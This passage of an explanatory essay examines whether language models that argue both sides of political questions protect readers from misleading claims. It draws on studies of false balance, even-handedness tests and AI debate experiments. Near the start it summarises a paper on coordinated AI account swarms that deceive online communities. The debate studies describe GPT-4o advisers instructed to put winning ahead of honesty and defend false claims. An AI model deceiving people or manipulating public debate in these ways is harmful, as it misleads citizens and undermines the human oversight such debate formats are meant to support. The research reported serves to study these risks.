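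Schroeder and colleagues warn of a more advanced version in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025). They imagine large groups of AI-controlled accounts, each with a lasting identity and a memory, that join online communities, coordinate with one another and adjust their messages to people's reactions. A human supervisor would set the goal and leave the rest to the software. The necessary capabilities exist separately, but the paper does not measure such a swarm's effect on a real debate. The public evidence on the campaigns above shows what the accounts posted, but little about whether readers came to overestimate support for a view.

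### Flooded consultations

Many institutions rely on the effort it takes to write to them. An official who receives 500 individually written letters about a planning decision can assume that a good number of people care about it. Narayanan points out in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* that a model removes most of this effort. His examples include letters to politicians, comments on proposed regulations and testimony at public hearings.

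The clearest measurement he cites comes from a Yale study of 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com. Applicants who used AI heard back more often, but the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a reply fell by 51 percent. Employers gave more weight to work history. Officials could similarly stop treating a thoughtful letter as a sign of real concern, which would hurt people who wrote their own.

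Flooding a public consultation with fake comments does not require a language model. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of American net neutrality rules were fake. Many followed a few templates, which helped investigators find them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed that a language model could write comments without relying on templates. He submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2 to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of all the comments, and the government accepted them until Weiss asked it to remove them. The test showed that a model far weaker than today's could flood a consultation, but not that this would change an agency's decision. Agencies are supposed to consider the substance of comments rather than count them.

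### Distrust

Campaigns may also lose trust when people learn that they use AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to evaluate a planned contact from a campaign about an issue they cared about. Each participant received a randomly assigned description in which the contact came from a person or a chatbot and aimed to inform or to persuade.

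In both countries, people found contact by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also expected it to do less good, were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future, and trusted the organization behind it less. People gave similarly worse ratings to contact meant to persuade than to contact meant to inform, whoever made it. Participants only read a description, so their reactions to a real conversation might be milder. The experiment measured trust in organizations that use chatbots, so it didn't test the broader fear that people will stop trusting anything they read.

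Some distrust is useful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before a model tried to change their views. The warning helped them resist, but like the warning about ChatGPT's political bias, it could also protect false beliefs from accurate arguments.

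## The argument that showing both sides exposes misrepresentation

Gretz and colleagues ended their 2020 study with a short note on ethics. They accepted that people could misuse a system like theirs to generate false claims. But they argued that because the system writes arguments for both sides of a topic, any misrepresentation of one side "would be easily uncovered". They gave this idea one sentence and did not test it. The idea has a long history, and it can be argued more strongly than they argued it.

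### Mill's argument

The best-known defense of hearing both sides is chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," and he gave three reasons why nobody should silence an opinion, however unpopular. The opinion may be true, and people who suppress it assume that they cannot be wrong. It may be partly true, in which case it can supply what the accepted view leaves out. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear it forget the reasons for the true view and hold that view as a prejudice.

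Mill counted suppressing facts and misstating the case among the gravest offenses in a debate, but he thought the law should not punish them, because people so often commit them in good faith. His remedy was to let an opponent reply, which he expected to help the calm bystander more than the committed partisan. For this to work, listeners should hear each side from people who really believe it, and they have to hear both: "there is always hope when people are forced to listen to both sides".

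Language models could make Mill's remedy much cheaper. A position that has no well-funded supporters can now have a fluent advocate within seconds. If a lobby group publishes a misleading claim about the minimum wage, a model can write the reply before most people have read the original. For this to expose the misrepresentation, five things have to be true:

1. The system can argue well for either side.
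2. The same reader sees both sides.
3. The case for one side answers whatever is misleading in the case for the other.
4. The reader can tell which is right.
5. The reader changes their beliefs accordingly.

The argument needs all five premises, so modest weaknesses in each one compound. If each premise held in 80 percent of the cases where the earlier ones did, all five would hold in only about a third of cases. Premises 1 to 3 depend on what the system writes and who reads it. Premises 4 and 5 depend on readers' judgment, which researchers have tested by having AI advisers debate in front of a judge.

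### Can the system argue for either side?

Current models can mostly argue either side of an issue. In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, models argued the side they were assigned in every conversation. The quality may still differ between sides. Lin and colleagues found that models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, even when instructed to be truthful.

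The IBM system was less balanced than the ethics note suggests. The procedure did not ensure that both sides were equally represented, so all seven texts the program kept for a topic could have been on the same side.

Mill's condition that advocates should believe what they argue is harder for a model to meet, but imitating a believer well may be enough. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the goal of passing the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in terms its supporters would recognize and endorse.

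### Does the same reader see both sides?

A system that can argue both sides still writes only what its user requests. A lobby group can ask for 200 claims against a $15 minimum wage and publish those, or ask for both sides and delete the claims in favor. Readers are no better protected than if the system could argue only one side.

Models sometimes mention the other side without being asked. Anthropic gave six models requests written from one political side or the other, such as for a persuasive essay, and measured how often the answers acknowledged opposing views. The highest rates were 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 percent for Grok 4 and 31 percent for Llama 4. But when an answer includes opposing views, the user can delete them before publishing.

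The group's opponents may publish the other side, at least on a prominent issue. But readers still have to come across it, and people tend to prefer material that agrees with them, a tendency psychologists call *selective exposure*. In 2009 William Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants and found that people chose agreeable information about twice as often as disagreeable information. In 2017 Jeremy Frimer and colleagues offered supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage a chance to win $10 if they read the other side's arguments, or $7 if they read their own side's. About two-thirds of each group chose to read their own side's arguments for the smaller prize.

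People with this preference still see news from the other side. Andrew Guess tracked Americans' web browsing and reported in 2021 that most Democrats and Republicans had fairly moderate news diets that largely overlapped. But for the both-sides argument to hold, people must also see replies to the particular claims they read. Someone who reads about the invented Ohio survey and later reads a sensible article on wages has seen both sides, but has not seen a reply to the survey.

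The premise is most realistic when one organization controls the whole presentation. California, for example, sends voters a guide that prints an argument for and an argument against each ballot measure, with a rebuttal to each. A chatbot that answers a neutral question can do the same in a single reply. Both examples depend on the organization choosing to be fair, which a misuser would not do.

### Do the two sides answer each other?

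The IBM system wrote each claim from the topic alone, without using the other side's claims, so two opposing lists may not address the same points. Gretz and colleagues inadvertently give an example when they compare generated claims with newspaper claims. Their system wrote that "the lottery could drive away investment", and the closest newspaper claim was that a lottery could be a significant source of revenue. These claims take opposite sides on lotteries, but knowing how much revenue a lottery raises does not tell a reader whether investors will leave.

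The table shows how this could happen with a $15 minimum wage.

| Against | For |
|---|---|
| A survey of 900 diners in Ohio found that a $15 wage would close one in three. (Invented) | Nobody who works full time should be poor. |
| Living costs are lower in small towns than in big cities. | The federal minimum has not risen since 2009. |
| Employers would replace cashiers with machines. | Better-paid workers are less likely to quit. |

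A reader who studies all six claims will learn that people disagree, but will find no reason to doubt the survey. Longer lists help only a little. Suppose the topic involves 20 separate considerations, and the other side's list covers seven of them at random. If a claim about one consideration is false, there is a 35 percent chance that the other side's list covers the same consideration, and even then it may not address the falsehood.

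Advocates answer an argument better when they can read it first, as California's rebuttals require. In 2020 researchers were already building programs to write rebuttals, as a separate task from writing claims, and a current chatbot can rebut a paragraph on request. Ordinary articles sometimes answer each other too. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) collected web pages that disagree about questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. One page reported that people who consumed large quantities of artificial sweeteners had a 13 percent higher risk of cancer. An opposing page described what appears to be the same study and added that the study could not prove aspartame was the cause. Someone who read both would learn the main weakness of the evidence.

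How well a rebuttal works depends on what is wrong with the original claim. An opponent has an incentive to supply what a selective claim leaves out. If one side cites only the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of 1.3 million lost jobs, the other will mention the 17 million workers who would get raises. A rebuttal is especially useful here because a fact-checker who checks one sentence at a time would miss the omission. Invented evidence is harder for an opponent to rebut. An advocate who hasn't checked whether the Ohio survey exists may reply that diner owners always predict disaster, which concedes that the survey is real.

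### When both sides are wrong

Suppose one side cites the Ohio survey and the other replies that no study has ever found that raising the minimum wage costs jobs. The claims conflict, but both are false. A reader who assumes that one side must be right will reject one falsehood and accept the other. Splitting the difference is no better, because the midpoint between two false claims may be far from the truth.

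A model can easily produce such a pair because it learns popular falsehoods from its training text. When one of them has an equally popular false reply, a model asked for both sides is likely to give both falsehoods.

The two sides may also share an error. One campaigner might say that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.3 million jobs, and the other might answer that the raises justify losing that many. Both treat the number as certain, although the Congressional Budget Office gave a wide range. Neither has an obvious reason to mention the range, so the exchange leaves the reader overconfident in the estimate.

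### False balance

Even an honest exchange can mislead if the evidence strongly favors one side. Giving both sides equal room then creates *false balance*, because readers infer that the evidence for each is equally strong.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, looked for this in American reporting on global warming. They found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002 in four leading newspapers and sampled 636, about every sixth one. Of these, 340 discussed whether human activity was contributing to the warming. They sorted these 340 by how much space each gave to the alternative view that natural variation explained all of the warming.

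| Coverage | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to both views | 53% |
| Both views, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35% |
| Both views, with emphasis on doubts about it | 6% |
| Only the human contribution | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared this coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 1988 and 1989, the difference could have been due to chance. In every year studied from 1990 onward, the newspapers gave reliably more room to doubts than the reports did. Most of the balanced articles probably came from reporters following an ordinary rule of fairness.

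The study also counted balanced coverage of what to do about warming as biased, on the grounds that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem in reporting on the science but objects to this step because it confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people should do. This is a good objection because scientists can estimate how much warming a policy would prevent, but whether that is worth the cost is partly a question of values, and their agreement has less authority on such questions.

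In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) ran experiments on what readers conclude, which the newspaper study did not measure. He began with movies, because review sites count exactly how many critics liked each one. All participants saw the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews for ten unnamed movies and estimated each movie's overall score from 0 to 100. Critics had mostly praised five of the movies and were divided on the other five. One group also read an excerpt from each movie's most positive review and one from its most negative, labeled as such.

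In all three versions of the experiment, people who read these opposing excerpts distinguished less sharply between the praised movies and the divisive ones, even though everyone had the full count. The effect was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. It was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt before judging the movie, which made them pay attention to it. In that version they gave the praised movies 84 points on average, compared with 89 in the group that saw only the numbers. The evidence that the excerpts made individual estimates less accurate is weaker, since that result was reliable in only one of the three versions.

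Koehler then turned to economics. Each of 402 participants read one statement and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. About 90 percent agreed with the statements on carbon taxes and on surge pricing (charging more when demand is high). The panel was divided over the statements on robots and the minimum wage. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side perceived less agreement overall and were worse at telling the settled questions from the open ones. On the settled questions, they were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, readers of the comments were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

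Presenting one economist on each side gives roughly the right impression of expert opinion on the minimum wage but misleads people about the carbon tax, even next to accurate numbers. Koehler suggests several possible reasons, including that people may fail to discount a comment even when they know it was picked for being unusual, and that they may drift toward the midpoint when they see two opposing views. He asked about experts' opinions rather than participants' own, but Northwestern University (2022) reports research in which false balance led audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change.

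Language models do not necessarily copy the newspapers' habit of false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of the three models it tested moved toward false balance on climate change when users sounded skeptical. A Llama model instead asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often, while a Mistral model hardly changed. False balance is more likely when an operator asks for equal cases, as the both-sides remedy requires.

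### Equal room or a weighted summary

The alternative is to give each view space in proportion to the evidence for it and tell readers which view most of the evidence supports. The BBC and NPR have adopted versions of this rule. Koehler's results suggest that adding a sentence about the consensus to two equal quotations does not fully correct the impression they leave, so the space and examples given to each view need to be in proportion too.

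Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who argued that giving both sides equal weight is a basic check on bias in political and social questions but causes problems in scientific ones. The minimum wage debate involves both kinds of question, so a fair presentation has to treat them differently.

| Question | Suitable presentation |
|---|---|
| Has any study found that minimum wages cost jobs? | A direct answer: many have, and many others found little or no effect |
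| How many jobs would a $15 minimum wage cost? | A weighted summary with the median estimate, the range and the reasons that studies differ |
| Are the raises worth the lost jobs? | Equal room for the best case on each side |

Dividing a dispute this way is harder than it looks in the table. Gretz and colleagues' raters barely agreed on which claims were factual and which were opinions. Someone also has to weigh the evidence, and Mill's warning applies to that person, since a consensus can be wrong. A weighted summary should therefore still give the minority's best argument, so that readers can see what would change the conclusion. Giving two sides equal room can also leave out other positions. A debate for and against a $15 minimum wage omits people who would prefer $12, different minimums for different regions, or tax credits for low-paid workers.

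Language models increasingly weigh the two sides for readers when answering questions from web pages. The models that Wan and colleagues tested, now several generations old, did this badly. Adding a line to a page saying it was about the user's question made the models adopt the page's answer more often, while adding scientific references had no effect or made them adopt it less often.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a newer approach for cases where the retrieved documents are accurate but mostly favor one side. It selects a more balanced set of documents and instructs the model not to treat a document's length or strong language as a sign of reliability, and to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. This makes sense if someone has flooded the web with one-sided material, but equal weighing could create false balance if the documents lean one way because the evidence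 does. The instruction also tells the model to reflect disagreement in its answer if the question is genuinely contested, so the model still has to determine whether it is.

### How developers measure even-handedness

AI companies have commercial and political reasons to show that their models are fair. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic defines *political even-handedness* as treating opposing viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis".

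Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as one essay defending Democratic health policy and another defending Republican health policy. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the answers. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader has three possible verdicts: one answer is better, the other is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5.

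By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, gives 98.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came on requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to convince the user of a position.

The choice of grader matters somewhat. GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 92 percent of pairs, but they could often agree by chance because most pairs were even-handed. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.55 out of 1. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

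A model can score highly by serving both sides equally well, even if what it tells them is false. The grader considers accuracy when it compares explanations, analysis or advice, but for arguments it considers evidence and persuasiveness. Evidence includes things like reputable statistics, but the grader has no fact-checking step, so two essays that each cite a convincing invented survey could pass. A model that wrote a strong essay for a well-supported position and a hesitant one for a badly supported position could fail, even though the difference would be informative. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate goal and tests it separately, and the results can differ. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 gave more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5 because it declined to answer less often.

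The test also compares answers that different people would receive. If a Democrat asks for a Democratic essay and a Republican asks for a Republican one, the model can treat them equally while showing each only one side. A model could therefore score 100 percent and still give every user one-sided answers. Anthropic's separate measure of how often answers acknowledge opposing views is more relevant to the both-sides argument.

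Anthropic notes that its test covers mainly American politics and single replies. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies a similar comparison to international conflicts, using pairs of legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries. One Qwen3.5 model rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3 percent of pairs, and another did so in 14.2 percent. The other models did so in at most 2.8 percent.

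Other measures define neutrality differently, and each definition has its own gap:

- *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) calls an answer neutral if people on both sides approve of it about equally. In 208,152 ratings by 7,434 people, every model except Grok received more approval from liberals than from conservatives. But people can approve of a false answer, and may dislike a true one.
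- *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) asks language models to judge whether encyclopedia articles present significant views "fairly and proportionally" without exaggerating fringe ones. This is close to a weighted summary, but the judge has to know what the right proportions are.
- *NewsBench* (2026) first sorts questions by type, such as factual questions, questions with a false premise and questions about what people should do, and then applies a different standard to each. Experts developed the standards, which so far cover only American politics.

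*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) comes closest to measuring one-sided claims. It asks about each of 100 topics in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, for about 500 questions in total. One of the five faults it scores is "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasizing one view or leaving others out where several are legitimate. When bias appeared, mostly in response to emotionally charged questions, this was among the most common faults. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any political bias, though the test left out answers based on web search. The test also does not count one-sidedness as a fault if the user asked for it, so it would not penalize a model for writing 200 claims against the minimum wage at a lobby group's request.

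## Whether people who see both sides find the error

The last two premises of the both-sides argument are that readers who have seen both cases can tell which one is right, and that they change their minds if they were wrong. The persuasion experiments give some reason for doubt, because participants hardly noticed when a model's claims were inaccurate. But those participants heard only one side, and an opponent might have pointed out what they missed.

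Some of the best evidence comes from research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a human judge decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare this format, called *debate*, with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time. The judge answers the question before and after hearing the arguments.

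### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The participants were 34 Americans with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The claims were narrower than these beliefs. One was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking viruses, which is true but might sound wrong to a firm supporter of masks. Before the debates, the mainstream group judged 64 percent of the claims correctly and the skeptics 62 percent, so mainstream beliefs gave little advantage.

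The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave them web sources for the true and the false version of each claim, so a copy defending a falsehood could cite real misinformation. They instructed the single adviser to put winning ahead of honesty. Judges read three rounds of argument and could ask questions but could not open the sources. Each format had 448 sessions, averaging about 11 minutes.

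| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The study's abstract reports a 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges, but this is the gap between their final scores in the two formats, and about half of it arose because the single adviser made them less accurate. For the skeptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The comparison may also slightly overstate the benefit of debate, because the debates came second and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, whom they chose for their thoughtful engagement in the first round.

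Judges who heard a single adviser ended up right 84 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 37 percent of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Judges who heard a debate were right 70 percent of the time. Hearing both sides therefore greatly helps people who would otherwise hear only the false one, which is the situation that misuse creates, but it makes errors more likely for people who would otherwise hear only the true one.

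At these rates, a debate would beat a single adviser only if the adviser was right less than about 70 percent of the time. Chatbots did better than that in NPR's test of foreign propaganda. The two tests are very different, but the comparison suggests that replacing every chatbot answer with a debate could leave people worse informed.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Most people had opinions about COVID-19 before they joined the study. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead chose ten scientific subjects that few people know much about, such as quantum computers and synthetic embryos. They collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns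 of up to 100 words.

In the main debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser, and their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy across the roughly 324 people in all three groups rose from about 48 to 59 percent. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than the headline figure of 16. The debate group's final score of 57.6 percent is also not reliably better than guessing, because the group had only 92 people.

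A debate about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s shows why the task was hard. The adviser defending the truth explained that the Concorde was already carrying passengers in 1976 and that a US ban kept it off profitable routes. Its opponent, which had to argue that supersonic passenger flight had never worked, replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who remembers the Concorde can see who is right. Other readers saw two models confidently contradict each other about a basic fact, and they could not look it up under the study's rules.

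Judges do better when something outside the argument confirms the evidence. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2024 reading-comprehension experiment in which human judges of debates reached up to 88 percent accuracy. The advisers could quote from a text the judges could not see, and the judges could tell which quotations were genuine. An adviser could still quote selectively but could not have passed off an invented Ohio survey as part of the text. Debate experiments overall have had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates without full access to the text did not help, and later experiments that gave the advisers no private information found no consistent benefit over letting the judge answer directly.

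A model could also read both sides on the public's behalf, but AI judges' results vary widely. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance, and that of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate their human judges, with the same backgrounds and beliefs, and the imitations were 78.5 percent accurate, more than the human judges themselves.

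### How many errors survive

Gretz and colleagues expected that anyone who saw both sides would easily uncover a misrepresentation. Final accuracy is an imperfect test of this, because it counts people who corrected an error together with people who knew the answer all along. The percentages in the two studies can be used to calculate how many judgments changed in each direction.

| Study and format | Wrong at first, right afterward | Right at first, wrong afterward |
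|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, one adviser | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Unfamiliar science, one adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

"Easily uncovered" greatly overstates how readily people found the errors. After a debate, 30 percent of judgments about COVID-19 and 42 percent of those about unfamiliar science were wrong. More than half of people's initial errors remained, even though a capable opponent had just argued for the right answer.

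Debate also corrected no more errors than a single adviser did, although the single adviser was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time. Its advantage in both studies was that fewer people gave up a correct answer. In the COVID-19 study, most of this difference came from the mainstream judges, who did so in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of sessions with one adviser. Hearing an opposing voice seems to give people a reason to keep a correct belief that they might otherwise have abandoned after a fluent argument against it.

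People who were confident in a wrong answer were harder to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 62 percent of the time if their confidence was low and 33 percent of the time if it was high. This is a problem for the fifth premise, that readers revise their beliefs, because the people who most need correcting may be the least likely to accept it. However, the skeptics as a group were no more stubborn than the others and gained just as much from debate.

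Debate slightly improved people's sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how likely people thought they were to be right and whether they were. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says "50 percent" scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser. Carro and colleagues similarly found that a single adviser raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving accuracy. Confidence after a debate was more informative, but about a quarter of even the surest judgments were wrong.

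A defender of the both-sides argument could reply that one alert reader is enough to expose a falsehood. If a journalist searches for the Ohio survey and finds nothing, the journalist can tell everyone else. This reply works well for claims that many people see, but less well for claims a chatbot makes in a private conversation. It also changes the argument, because the protection then comes from someone who checked the evidence, and the public still has to believe the journalist over the campaign.

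Pooling ordinary readers' judgments helps less than one might hope. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right 43 percent of the time before the debate and 63 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help.

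### When opposing messages cancel out

In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on competing *frames*, messages that draw attention to one consideration in a dispute. In an experiment about a proposal to limit urban growth, a strong frame for the proposal emphasized preserving open space, and a strong frame against it emphasized the economic costs. People who saw only one of these moved toward its side, while people who saw both ended up with opinions fairly close to those of people who had seen neither. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, the strong frame usually had more influence, even if people saw the weak one more often.

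This is reassuring about propaganda that relies on repetition. But Chong and Druckman counted a frame as strong if a separate group of people had rated it effective, whether or not it was accurate. An honest argument and an invented survey that readers find convincing could therefore cancel each other out.

When two messages cancel out, people return to the beliefs they started with, which may be wrong. Suppose voters believe on average that a $15 minimum wage would cost 3 million jobs, while the Congressional Budget Office's median estimate is 1.3 million. If one campaign raises the voters' guess by half a million and another lowers it by the same amount, they still overestimate the job losses by 1.7 million. A voter who began with an accurate estimate would still have one after the same exchange.

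In the debate experiments, accuracy rose by about 7 points on COVID-19 and 10 on unfamiliar science. It would have stayed the same if the arguments had merely canceled out, so the true side had a modest advantage.

Opposing messages also have to arrive close together. In a 2010 follow-up, Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separated two messages, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message were an exception. A campaign could exploit this by publishing a false claim on the eve of a vote, when opposing messages from the previous month no longer have much effect and opponents have no time to reply.

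### What the experiments supply and public life lacks

The debate experiments gave readers several advantages that they seldom have in an ordinary dispute.

| In the experiments | In many public disputes |
|---|---|
| The same model argues both sides, so the advocates are equally skilled. | One side may have more money, better writers or more accounts. |
| Each advocate reads the other's arguments and answers them. | Opponents often address different points or never see the claim. |
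| In the COVID-19 study, advocates cite their sources. | Many posts cite nothing. |
| Judges are paid to read both cases in full. | People skim, and can stop reading whenever they like. |
| One of two answers is correct, and the researchers know which. | The best answer may be a range, or may depend on values. |

The researchers also selected careful readers. Rahman and colleagues chose their 68 judges from 650 candidates, partly for the clarity and thoroughness of their answers. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too fast. For all these reasons, the results probably overstate how well people would judge two opposing posts on a social network.

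However, the experiments withheld sources of information that people normally have. Outside a study, a reader can search for the Ohio survey, ask a friend who runs a diner, or notice that one of the two sources has been wrong before. Readers who do this may do better than the judges did.

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a model given the full transcript of a misleading conversation quickly reversed that conversation's effect on people's beliefs. The model's task was to rebut the false claims, so the setup was closer to a single adviser arguing for the truth than to a debate. Someone also had to decide in advance which side was wrong.

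### Policy questions without a correct answer

Researchers cannot score a person's view on whether raises for 17 million workers justify the lost jobs, because part of the disagreement is about values. They can instead compare how people's views change with how views change in a process that many people consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used *deliberative polls* for this comparison. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s. The organizers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, then give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the poll again.

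Hewitt and colleagues took the results of four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, that covered 65 proposals. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned most of them to discuss one group of these proposals with one of six popular chatbots, and the rest to chat about travel. The discussions lasted 10 minutes on average.

The chatbots in the policy discussions had no instructions to persuade anyone or to present both sides. The supplement to *DeliberationBench* gives their entire system prompt, which contains only an instruction not to disclose their model name or company. The study encouraged participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, and the suggested opening message asked it to help them explore their own views. The study therefore measures what ordinary chatbots do in a friendly conversation, and is only indirect evidence about the effect of showing people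 both sides.

On average, opinions shifted in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant both for political proposals, such as tax changes and ranked-choice voting, and for proposals about how chatbots should behave. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the issue seems to have caused it. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a chatbot with no assigned side moves people's opinions roughly as balanced information and discussion would.

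But the conversations did not bring people closer together. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, it was essentially unchanged (0.03 points wider). The overall spread of opinion grew slightly, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a person with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this. That explanation would fit Mill's advice to hear each side from people who really believe it, as participants in a deliberative poll do but chatbot users do not. The polls also gave people far more time and information than a ten-minute chat, so the presence of real opponents may not have been the reason the gap narrowed.

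## What claim detectors measure

Filtering, the other proposed protection, does not require readers to find the error, but its effectiveness depends on what the classifier's score measures. People confuse five kinds of tool and sometimes call several of them claim detectors.

| Tool | Question | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Claim detection | Is this text a claim about the topic? | A score from 0 to 1 |
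| Stance detection | Does it support or oppose the proposal? | For, against or neither |
| Check-worthiness scoring | Should a fact-checker look at it? | A score for ranking texts |
| Fact verification | Is it true, judging by the evidence? | Supported, refuted or not enough evidence |
| Machine-text detection | Did a language model write it? | A probability |

Argument mining counts opinions as claims, while fact-checking counts only statements that evidence could confirm or refute. *AFaCTA* (2024), which describes a tool for labeling such statements, always calls them "factual claims" to avoid confusing the two meanings. "We need to cut the business tax rate in America" is a claim in argument mining, but a well-known labeling guide for fact-checking lists it as a sentence with no factual claim.

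### How developers build a claim detector

*Corpus Wide Argument Mining* (Ein-Dor, Shnarch and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail the method IBM researchers used for a closely related tool, which finds evidence. They searched some 400 million newspaper and journal articles for sentences that reported a study or an expert's view bearing on a proposal. They used the same approach for claims, and Gretz and colleagues describe their claim detector as similar.

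The researchers first used a search program to collect candidate sentences that contained the topic and certain other words. One search required a word related to studies, then "that", then the topic, then a word with a positive or negative tone. Ten crowd workers judged whether each candidate was the right kind of evidence, and the majority decided its label. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels, had people label its 40 highest-scoring sentences for each proposal and type of evidence, and retrained it. Repeating this process gave them more examples of real evidence, which is rare in newspapers, and showed them the classifier's most confident mistakes.

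They ended up with 198,457 labeled sentences, about a third of them positive. They used these to fine-tune BERT, a 2018 Google language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. The classifier takes a sentence and a proposal and returns a score. On 100 new proposals, 95 percent of the 40 top-ranked sentences were the right kind of evidence.

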